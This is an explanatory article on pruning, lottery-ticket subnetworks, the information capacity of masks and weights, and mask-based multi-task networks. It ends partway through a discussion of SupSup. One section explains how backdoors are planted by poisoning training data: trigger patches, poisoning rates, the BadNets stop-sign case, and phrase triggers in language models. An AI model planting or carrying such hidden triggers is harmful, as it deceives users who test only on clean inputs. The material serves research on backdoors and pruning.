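# How sparse subnetworks hold several tasks and backdoor triggers alongside normal behaviour

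## Sparse subnetworks, lottery tickets and backdoors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights and a large language model has billions, usually far more than the task requires. Engineers can often set most of the weights to zero, retrain the rest for a while and lose little accuracy. This is called pruning, and the remaining weights form a sparse subnetwork.

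One set of weights can also hold more than one behaviour. An attacker who adds doctored examples to the training data can produce a classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain sticker appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Pruning began as a way to save memory and backdoors as a security problem, but researchers can use pruning to study backdoors by removing some weights and checking which behaviour disappears.

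### Masks on a network of six weights

A network computes f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. A mask m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives m ⊙ w, which keeps the weights where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. The subnetwork is f(x; m ⊙ w).

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

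f(x; w) = w₅ · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₆ · max(0, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)

Suppose training ends at w = (1.0, 0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 2.0, −1.0). On the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units are 2.1 and 0.8, and the output is 2.0 × 2.1 − 0.8 = 3.4. The mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) removes the two small weights. The hidden units are then 2.0 and 1.0, and the output is 3.0, which is close to the original 3.4.

Masks that remove more weights produce different functions. With the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), the network computes 2 · max(0, x₁), which does not depend on x₂. With (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), it computes −max(0, x₂), which does not depend on x₁. Six weights allow 2⁶ = 64 masks, and d weights allow 2ᵈ, so even a modest network contains an enormous number of subnetworks.

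Sparsity is the share of weights removed, and density is the share kept. For example, a network with 266,000 weights at 95% sparsity keeps 5% of them, or 13,300. Some papers, including the one that started the lottery ticket debate, instead use "sparsity" for the share kept.

### Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

The standard way to find a good mask is iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats a short loop:

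1. Draw random starting weights w₀ and begin with a mask of all ones.
2. Train f(x; m ⊙ w₀) to the end, holding the masked weights at zero.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute value and mask out the smallest, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset every remaining weight to its value in w₀ and return to step 2, until the network is as sparse as desired.

If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, the density after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, or about 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and just under 5% after fourteen. Reaching 95% sparsity therefore takes fourteen full training runs, plus one more to train the resulting subnetwork.

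Suppose the six-weight network starts at w₀ = (0.3, 0.4, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1). Cutting the two weights that are smallest in magnitude after training and resetting the others to their starting values gives (0.3, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1). The two cut weights were among the largest in magnitude at the start, so no one could have identified them from w₀ alone. The mask therefore carries information from the full training run, even though the surviving weights have their starting values.

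Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended older pruning methods by resetting the remaining weights to their initial values. Practitioners had found that pruned architectures trained poorly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a dense (unpruned) network with random initial weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random initial weights happened to suit training.

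Frankle and Carbin's cleanest evidence came from LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. With 21.1% of the weights kept, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network did. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% kept, a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to that network's level only at 3.6%. The pattern of connections alone did not explain the result. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights, the networks began losing accuracy at 21.1% kept, whereas the original tickets did not until 2.9%.

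It is less clear which property of the initial weights matters. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a ticket still trains after its weights are redrawn, as long as each weight keeps its original sign. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) supports the same idea in its subtitle. The ticket's structure also matters. Frankle (2023), in a thesis also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reports that shuffling the positions of the missing weights within each layer lowers accuracy.

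The original method was less reliable on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin already had trouble with VGG-19 and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the usual learning rate, the supposed tickets did no better than reinitialised ones, and the method worked only with a lower rate or one that rose gradually from zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this by training the full network briefly, saving a checkpoint, and resetting the surviving weights to that checkpoint in step 4 instead of to w₀.

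| Network | Images | Accuracy lost when resetting to the start | Reset point that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% of the way through training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% |

Frankle and colleagues explain this by stability. They trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights, showing each copy the data in a different random order, and then measured the error of networks along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They counted the subnetwork as stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points everywhere on the line. At the highest sparsities they studied, subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test. LeNet passed at initialisation, but the larger networks passed only after some training.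 Frankle and colleagues reserve "winning ticket" for subnetworks reset to their initial weights and call those reset to weights from later in training "matching". *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) more simply calls both "winning tickets".

How far a network can be pruned without performing worse depends on the network. Frankle and colleagues found that randomly chosen masks match the full ResNet-20 while more than 80% of its weights remain. Between 80% and 13.4%, only masks from iterative magnitude pruning match it, and below 13.4% no method they tried did. For VGG-16, which has about fifty times as many weights, the corresponding thresholds are 16.8% and 1.2%. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor measure of how much spare capacity a subnetwork has, because that also depends on the size of the original network and the difficulty of the task.

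Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork. This claim is much stronger than the lottery ticket hypothesis itself, and they said explicitly that they had not tested it. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) give some reason for caution in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. With a more stable training method, they could reset large networks to their initial weights after all, but the tickets seemed to retrain to the same region of weight space that the dense network had reached. They concluded that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network, which would make a ticket partly a record of where that training led.

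### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People cite the lottery ticket result in support of two other claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The oldest finding is that a trained network can lose most of its weights and keep working. In this kind of pruning, the remaining weights keep their trained values and are usually trained further. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million without losing accuracy.

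Language models have been harder to prune. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the next word better. The intact model scores 5.47. Removing 90% of the weights in one step with SparseGPT, a common pruning method, raised perplexity to 1,514. Retraining the remaining weights lowered it to 13.41, while removing weights gradually during training gave 11.60. Even at 95% sparsity, the gradual method gave 13.48. Most of the recovery therefore comes from retraining, and a study that prunes a language model without retraining it may be measuring general damage.

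Perplexity can make a pruned model look better than it is, though. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a method that needs less compute on the same model and also tested the pruned model on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. Average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 49.2% at 70% sparsity and to 38.8% at 90%. A crudely pruned version with a perplexity of around 50,000, effectively a broken model, still scored 33.6%, only about five points below the 90%-sparse model.

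The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a sparse subnetwork can be trained alone, from its original or early weights. This claim does not follow from the success of pruning. Jang and colleagues start from a fully trained model and keep what it has learned, so their 95%-sparse model is not evidence that the same 5% of weights could have learned language on their own.

A network with random weights can contain a subnetwork that works without any weight training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found a subnetwork with 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50 that classifies 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same score as a trained ResNet-34 of similar size. The mask that selects such a subnetwork is called a supermask, and it is learned by choosing which weights to keep, without changing their values.

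### What a backdoor is

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Suppose an attacker chooses "aeroplane" as the target class in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The attacker takes 500 images of other classes (1% of the set), pastes a small white square, the trigger, into the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". A classifier trained normally on all 50,000 images learns the ordinary task, but it also learns that a white square in that corner means "aeroplane", because that is the easiest rule that fits the altered images.

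Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. Suppose the classifier gets 9,350 of the 10,000 untouched test images right, a clean accuracy of 93.5%. The attacker then pastes the square onto the 9,000 test images that do not show aeroplanes, and the classifier labels 8,910 of them "aeroplane", an attack success rate of 99%. The second count leaves out real aeroplanes because a classifier without the backdoor would label those "aeroplane" too. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of pruning in poisoned classifiers, calls clean accuracy "standard accuracy" and the backdoor a "Trojan", but the measurements are essentially the same.

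Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a backdoor can work almost always while barely affecting accuracy on clean inputs. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger on MNIST and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the false label. A user who checks the network on ordinary data would not notice the backdoor. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

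Gu and colleagues reported that their attack on digit recognition succeeded with triggered images making up as little as 10% of the training set. Later work uses smaller shares. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 attacks and 32 defences at five poisoning shares between 0.1% and 10%, including 1%. In language models the trigger is a word or phrase instead of a patch, and the hidden behaviour can be a whole passage of text.

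*BadNets* explains that an attacker who could choose the architecture would build one network to read the digit, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer to choose between their answers. But the user fixes the architecture, so a single network has to do both jobs. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons near the output that fired only when the trigger was present. These neurons look like a separate subnetwork, but Gu and colleagues found no early filters reserved for the trigger in that detector, although they had found some in the digit classifier. The neurons near the output may well rely on earlier weights that the detector also needs for ordinary signs.

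Different behaviours can use different weights. In the six-weight network, the response to x₁ uses w₁ and w₅ and the response to x₂ uses w₄ and w₆, so a mask can remove either response without affecting the other. The behaviours of a trained network may not separate this cleanly. The number of weights kept also matters. Each response in the example needs two weights, so a mask must keep four to preserve both, and if it keeps only two it can preserve only one. A real network limited to few weights might lose the backdoor, perform worse on its main task, or use the same weights for both.

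## How much information a sparse subnetwork can hold

A pruned network can hold a second behaviour only if it can store the information that behaviour requires. A subnetwork stores information both in the values of the weights it keeps and in the mask, which is the choice of which weights to keep. In the supermasks of Ramanujan and colleagues, for example, the weights are random and never change, so everything the network has learned about ImageNet is in the mask.

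### Counting masks

The number of masks that keep exactly k of p weights is

C(p, k) = p! / (k! (p − k)!)

The six-weight network has C(6, 4) = 15 masks that keep four weights. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a large network, the logarithm is very nearly

log₂ C(p, k) ≈ p · H(q), with H(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

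Here q = k/p is the density, and H(q), the binary entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record whether a weight is kept. With a million weights at 95% sparsity, q is 0.05 and H(q) is 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286. The mask can therefore carry about 286,000 bits, or 5.7 for each of the 50,000 weights it keeps.

| Sparsity | Weights kept | Most the mask can carry | Per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
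| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 90% | 100,000 | 469,000 bits | 4.7 bits |
| 95% | 50,000 | 286,000 bits | 5.7 bits |
| 99% | 10,000 | 81,000 bits | 8.1 bits |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 11,400 bits | 11.4 bits |

Above 50% sparsity, the total information a mask can hold falls because fewer masks are possible. The information per kept weight rises, however, because there are more candidates for each weight kept. The number of possible masks also limits how much information a second mask over the same weights can add, which matters when one network uses different masks for different tasks.

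These figures are upper limits on how much information a mask can hold about the training data. A mask drawn at random also takes 286,000 bits to specify, but none of those bits depend on the data. The information a mask m holds about the data D is their mutual information, I(m; D), which is the uncertainty about the mask minus the uncertainty that remains once the data are known. It is zero for a random mask and at most 286,000 bits for any mask in the 95% example. A mask from iterative magnitude pruning falls somewhere in between, because it depends on the data but also on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

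### The effective parameter count

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, use this quantity to explain an awkward fact about winning tickets: they exist, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them without first training the full network. Methods that prune before training barely beat random masks. Kumar and colleagues propose that the number of kept weights is the wrong measure of a subnetwork's size, and that the mask's information about the data belongs in the count too. Up to logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is

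p_eff ≈ (number of kept weights) + I(m; D)

On this view, a mask learned from data is an additional set of parameters, each either zero or one. If an engineer prunes a million weights to 50,000 without using the data, the network has an effective parameter count of 50,000. If training determines the mask, the effective count could be as high as 50,000 + 286,000 = 336,000.

That sevenfold difference depends on ignoring the logarithmic factor. In the full theorem, the number of kept weights is multiplied by log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε), where W limits how far apart two settings of the weights can be, J measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, and ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level. If WJ/ε is 10, the factor is 9.2, and the effective count rises by about 60%, from 462,000 with no information in the mask to 748,000 with the maximum. The factor is probably larger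 in real networks, which would make the mask's share smaller.

The theorem extends the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for ordinary networks. That law concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, which is small for a smooth function. If a network with p weights fits n noisy training points, each with d input values, to an error ε below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly ε√(nd/p). Kumar and colleagues replace p with p_eff. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network therefore needs an effective parameter count of around 50,000 to fit 1,000 points of dimension 50 smoothly. With a quarter of that count, the minimum Lipschitz constant doubles.

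The result assumes that the training examples are drawn independently and that their inputs come from a mixture of not too many high-dimensional distributions. On each of these distributions, a smooth function must take nearly the same value almost everywhere, as it does on Gaussian data. The labels must contain noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs, and the network must have fitted some of that noise. The network's weights must be bounded, and small changes in them must produce small changes in the output.

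Given these, the argument is short:

1. A network that fits below the noise level must have outputs that correlate with the noise in the labels.
2. For a smooth function fixed in advance, that correlation is close to zero.
3. Training chooses the function after seeing the data, so it can find a larger correlation. A lemma from Xu and Raginsky limits how much larger by the mutual information between the chosen function and the data.
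4. That information is at most I(m; D) plus the bits needed to specify the kept weights, which together make up p_eff.

A mask chosen before training, without using the data, contributes nothing in step 4. Trying every possible mask on the data and keeping the best one does not avoid this limit, because the search makes the mask depend on the data.

The theorem gives only a necessary condition. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, writing a compressed copy of the dataset into the mask could raise the effective count without improving the network. They also assume, but do not prove, that iterative magnitude pruning produces masks with high mutual information. The theorem does not cover large language models that see each training example once, because such models do not fit the noise.

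### Memorising noisy data at equal sparsity

Estimating I(m; D) directly means estimating the probability of every mask, which is practical only for tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues did it for networks of 21 weights trained on six data points. Iterative magnitude pruning and pruning after training produced masks with more information than pruning at initialisation did. At high sparsity, though, pruning removed every weight from some layers, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that this experiment is representative.

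Their main test instead measures how much noisy data a subnetwork can memorise at a given sparsity. They compared iterative magnitude pruning, a single round of magnitude pruning after training, and three methods that prune at initialisation. Two of those, SNIP and GraSP, use the data to score the untrained weights, and the third, SynFlow, uses no data. There were three settings:

- Thirty random points with 30 input values each and random labels, learned by a network with two hidden layers. They averaged the results over 250 networks and datasets, and counted a point as memorised only if the network was highly confident of its label.
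- FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with heavy random noise (variance 3) added to the images and the labels left correct. The network again had two hidden layers, and they repeated the experiment ten times.
- A noisy version of CIFAR-10, learned by a four-layer convolutional network.

In all three, the subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning memorised the most at equal sparsity, and methods that train before pruning memorised more than those that do not. The theory predicts this ordering, but the ordering does not show that information in the mask is the cause, because a poorly chosen sparse network may also be harder to train.

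A second experiment measured the correlation between a network's outputs and the label noise during iterative pruning, with 1,000 training points of dimension 50. The correlation rose during training, dropped when 20% of the weights were pruned, and rose again in the next round. After about nine rounds, it began to decline permanently. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation that pruning in rounds helps because each round of training restores some of the information that the previous pruning removed.

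They also construct an extreme case, a network with one layer of random hidden units, so many that for every training point some unit responds only to that point. The mask keeps one such unit per point. With n kept weights, the subnetwork memorises n random labels, although its mask holds on the order of nd bits about the data. This requires a starting network whose size grows exponentially with nd.

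### Storing patterns by deletion alone

Deleting weights can also store data in far smaller networks. *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network* (López and Kinzel, 1996) studied the perceptron, a single unit that adds up N weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total. The perceptron started with random weights of +1 or −1 and had to learn random labels for random inputs only by having weights removed.

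Deleting the right weights from a perceptron with N random weights lets it store up to 0.59N patterns perfectly. With no deletions, it is right half the time by chance and stores essentially nothing, and with every weight deleted it cannot classify at all. It stores the most when about 32% of the weights remain, so a perceptron with 1,000 random weights can store some 590 patterns after losing around 680 weights.

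Counting the possible masks gives an upper limit on how many labels a mask can store. A mask chosen without regard to the labels gets all P of them right with probability 2⁻ᴾ. At 32% density there are about 2 to the power 0.90N masks, so if P is much above 0.90N, it is very unlikely that any of them works. The actual limit is lower because masks that share many weights tend to succeed or fail together. Storing 0.59N one-bit labels would use about two thirds of the 0.90N upper limit, or 1.8 bits per kept weight.

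López and Kinzel derived the 0.59 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous. To check it, they tried every mask on perceptrons with up to 24 weights and extrapolated from the results, which gave 0.586. When they drew the random weights from a normal distribution, capacity was lower over a wide range of densities, apparently because much of the pruning removed the largest weights.

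Knowing that a good mask exists doesn't make it much easier to find. In the worst case, the number of search steps grows exponentially with N, and López and Kinzel reported that no known method reached the theoretical capacity. Their quick alternative adds up how much each weight helps or hurts across all the patterns and deletes the weight if the sum falls below a threshold. By their formula, this stores about 0.4N patterns at the best density if the user accepts errors on 16% of them.

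Choosing positions also helps when the remaining weights can be trained. Cover and Gardner showed that a perceptron with N trainable weights can store up to 2N random patterns. Keeping a random share ρ of the weights lowers the limit to 2ρN, so a perceptron that keeps 50 of its 1,000 weights can store up to 100 patterns. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, calculate that choosing the positions to suit the data raises this limit. Just above 2ρN, a typical choice of positions fails, but exponentially many unusual choices still work. This is the clearest theoretical case of a data-dependent mask adding capacity at equal sparsity, although the calculation again relies on the replica method and covers only a single unit.

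### Random networks that contain good subnetworks

The same idea extends to networks with many layers. The subnetwork that a supermask selects is also called a strong lottery ticket. Malach and colleagues (2020) proved that a large enough random network can be pruned to approximate any given target network. Their proof needed the random network to be polynomially larger than the target, which can mean an enormous network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia and colleagues, 2020) showed that a random network wider than the target by only a logarithmic factor is enough.

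Pensia and colleagues start with a single weight. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.37, and the random network has six candidates to replace it: 0.84, −0.52, 0.27, −0.19, 0.63 and −0.90. Keeping 0.27, 0.63 and −0.52 gives 0.38. Six candidates have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each further candidate doubles that number, so the gap between the target and the nearest sum shrinks exponentially. An error of at most ε therefore requires only about log(1/ε) candidates. To approximate a linear function with d weights inside a network of l layers, they need on the order of d·log(dl/ε) random weights. With d = 1,000, l = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is around 14,000, up to a constant factor, compared with a million if the requirement grew as d².

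*A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) extends the argument to weights drawn from any distribution that contains a uniform one around zero. Specifying a weight to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and a mask over n random candidates can supply at most n bits, so the logarithmic number of candidates is close to the fewest that any construction of this kind could use.

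These theorems prove only that such subnetworks exist. Finding the best one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers optimize the mask with gradient descent. Ramanujan and colleagues' edge-popup method gives every weight a score, uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trains only the scores. The user must choose a density for each layer, and even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations.

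*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) removes that choice by making the real scores compete with an equal number of dummy scores. On FashionMNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, its untrained subnetworks reached 78.0% accuracy at 90% sparsity, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup, so the main advantage there is convenience. At 95% sparsity, edge-popup's accuracy fell to 60.6%.

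A comparison in the same experiments gives better evidence than the noisy-data test that masks hold information. Christopherson and colleagues took masks from iterative magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity, reset every surviving weight to its random starting value, and measured accuracy without further training. The subnetworks scored 64.2%, against 8.9% for random masks, about the level of guessing. Trainability cannot explain the difference, because the weights were not trained after the reset. The positions of the surviving weights already held most of the information needed to classify clothing.

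Untrained subnetworks are still less accurate than trained ones. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a subnetwork that keeps half of the random weights of Swin-T, an image transformer, compared with 87.3% when Swin-T is fully trained. ViT-base, another image transformer, reached 76% at 90% sparsity.

### Total capacity and information per connection

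Pruning usually lowers the total amount a network can store, but it can raise the amount stored per remaining connection. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) shows both effects in a model of associative memory, a network that recalls a stored pattern of active units from a similar one. The learning rule scores each pair of units by how consistently they are active or inactive together across the patterns, and connects them if the score exceeds a threshold. All connections have the same strength, so the memories are stored entirely in which connections exist.

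The information per connection is α·H(f)/R, where α is the number of patterns stored per unit, f is the share of units active in a pattern, and R is the share of possible connections that exist. Raising the threshold reduces both α and R. The connections with the weakest evidence are removed first, so α falls more slowly than R and the information per remaining connection rises.

The number of patterns stored per connection can also rise without selecting which connections to keep. Feng and Brunel found this in the same model when the available connections were a sparse random set. In the trained perceptron, removing weights at random leaves capacity at two patterns per weight, and only choosing them based on the data raises it. How much pruning increases efficiency therefore depends on how well the learning rule used the connections before pruning.

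*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that are sparse from the start, with only about one weight in 1,000 non-zero. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The model can therefore be widened while the number of non-zero weights stays fixed. By a count of the possible masks, each doubling of the total number of weights adds about one bit per non-zero weight to the information their positions could hold, though training may not use those bits.

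### Bits per parameter in language models

The value of a weight can hold at most as many bits as the computer uses to store it, usually 16 or 32. Trained language models store much less than that per weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on sequences with no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704.

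A trained model assigns a probability to each sequence, and those probabilities determine how many bits are needed to write the sequence down with the model's help. If a sequence now takes 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with ever larger datasets until the total stopped growing. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,600 sequences. Doubling the precision added only a third of a bit, so most of the extra digits store nothing. Since training may not find the best possible weights, Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on capacity. (Manoj and Blum's "memorisation capacity", which bears on when a backdoor can fit, is a different quantity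 and is not in bits.)

Studies that use facts instead of random tokens tend to find lower capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated 2 bits per parameter, even after rounding the weights to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits cuts this to roughly 0.7, according to the summary of their results in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). Models trained on each fact 100 times stored 1 bit per parameter, compared with 2 after 1,000 exposures.

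Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained for up to 40,000 exposures and searched for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a set. They report that capacity grows exponentially with the model's width, but this excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity and so grows with the set of facts. In their largest experiment, a model with a width of 19 learned 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. It needed only 4,617 parameters outside the table, but the table accounted for 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. The figure therefore stayed close to 2, even with up to forty times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li used.

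Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from how capacity is measured. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied two measures to the same 16-bit models, which had learned facts about invented people. The compression measure of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times higher than the paper's own measure, which scores six attributes of each person. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 for a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model) attached to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

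| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| *Linger and Lose* | Facts about invented people, compression measure | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.0 to 2.2 on larger sets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, adapter weights only | At least 2.0 |
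| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

In theory, the capacity is far higher. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N labels with about √N parameters. But N arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits. For a million labels, that is around 1,000 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold.

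All these measurements come from unpruned models. The studies of pruned language models count the training passages a model can still reproduce. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) tested Pythia models on 5,000 samples and found that they reproduced fewer of them after heavier pruning. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, from GPT-2-XL. The model reproduced 330 memorised sequences after losing heads chosen at random, and 473 after losing heads judged redundant. But random removal also raised perplexity from 10 to 147, so the lower count may only reflect general damage to the model.

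There still seems to be no figure for how many bits each kept weight stores in a pruned language model. If the 3.5 bits per weight that training achieved in dense transformers also applied to the million-weight network at 95% sparsity, its 50,000 kept weights would store 175,000 bits. That is less than the 286,000 bits its mask could carry, but the two numbers are not really comparable, because the first is extrapolated from training results and the mask figure is the most any method could achieve.

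## Assigning several tasks to masks within one network

In the six-weight network, one mask kept only the response to x₁ and another kept only the response to x₂. Engineers use masks in a similar way to make one network handle several tasks. Training a network on a new task usually damages its performance on earlier ones, because it changes weights that the earlier tasks relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Masks can prevent it by controlling which weights each task may use and change.

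PackNet trains weights for one task at a time and then freezes them. Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup) never trains the weights and learns only a mask for each task. Routing the Lottery lets the masks overlap and trains the shared weights on all the tasks together.

| Design | Fixed | Learned | Stored | How the mask is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Weights of earlier tasks | Free weights, for the current task | The weights, and which task claimed each one | The user names the task |
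| SupSup | All weights, at random values | One mask per task | A random seed and all the masks | The user names the task, or software infers it from the output |
| Routing the Lottery | The masks, once pruning ends | One mask per group of data, then the shared weights | The shared weights and all the masks | A known class, cluster or environment |

### PackNet and the supply of free weights

The method that Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) describe in *PackNet* works as follows:

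1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In every layer, set the smallest weights to zero, typically 50% or 75% of them, and retrain the rest briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
3. Freeze the surviving weights permanently.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still take part in the computation, but training cannot change them.
5. Prune the new task's weights in the same way, freeze the survivors, and continue until the tasks or the free weights run out.

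To run the second task, the software zeroes every weight that belongs to a later task. The masks are therefore nested, with the third task using its own weights and all those of the first two. They take little space to store, because the software only has to record which task each weight belongs to. That takes at most log₂ N bits per weight for N tasks, or 2 bits for four tasks, which adds about 34 MB to a 537 MB network. The user has to specify which task to run. The network cannot run several tasks in one pass, because each mask changes the values that pass between layers.

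Free weights run out quickly when each task keeps a fixed share of those left. If that share is half, task n gets N/2ⁿ of the N weights and leaves the same number free. PackNet can assign about 134 million weights in the image classifier VGG-16, so the first task would get 67 million, the fifth 4.2 million, the tenth 131,000 and the 27th about one. A smaller share r slows the decline, but the number left after n tasks, N(1 − r)ⁿ, still shrinks exponentially.

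Mallya and Lazebnik kept half the weights for ImageNet, then a quarter of the remaining free weights for each new task. The second task got 16.75 million weights and the third about 12.6 million, which left about 37.7 million free for the fourth. They added three tasks, identifying bird species, car models and kinds of flowers, and averaged the results over all six possible orders.

| Task | Error with only a new output layer | Error with PackNet | Error with a separate network |
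|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 10.1% | 8.7% |

The shared network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate ones. Adding a task never changed the results on earlier tasks, but error on a task was higher the later it was added. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task after ImageNet, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third. Removing 75% of the ImageNet weights instead of 50% raised ImageNet error to 30.9% but lowered the average error on cars to 15.8%.

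A new task may need few weights of its own if the frozen ones are useful to it. When Mallya and Lazebnik cut the cars task to 5% of the network's weights, its error rose only from 15.8% to 17.8%. The task evidently relied heavily on the ImageNet weights, so a task can depend on far more weights than are assigned to it.

### SupSup and the cost of its masks

In *Piggyback* (2018), Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik left a trained network unchanged and learned a mask over it for each new task. Each mask stores one bit per weight. In *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one. Every weight in a layer is +c or −c, chosen at random, and never changes, so later tasks cannot damage earlier ones. They learned a supermask for each task, using edge-popup or a similar method. A computer can regenerate the weights from the random seed,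 so only the seed, the masks and some normalisation statistics need storing.

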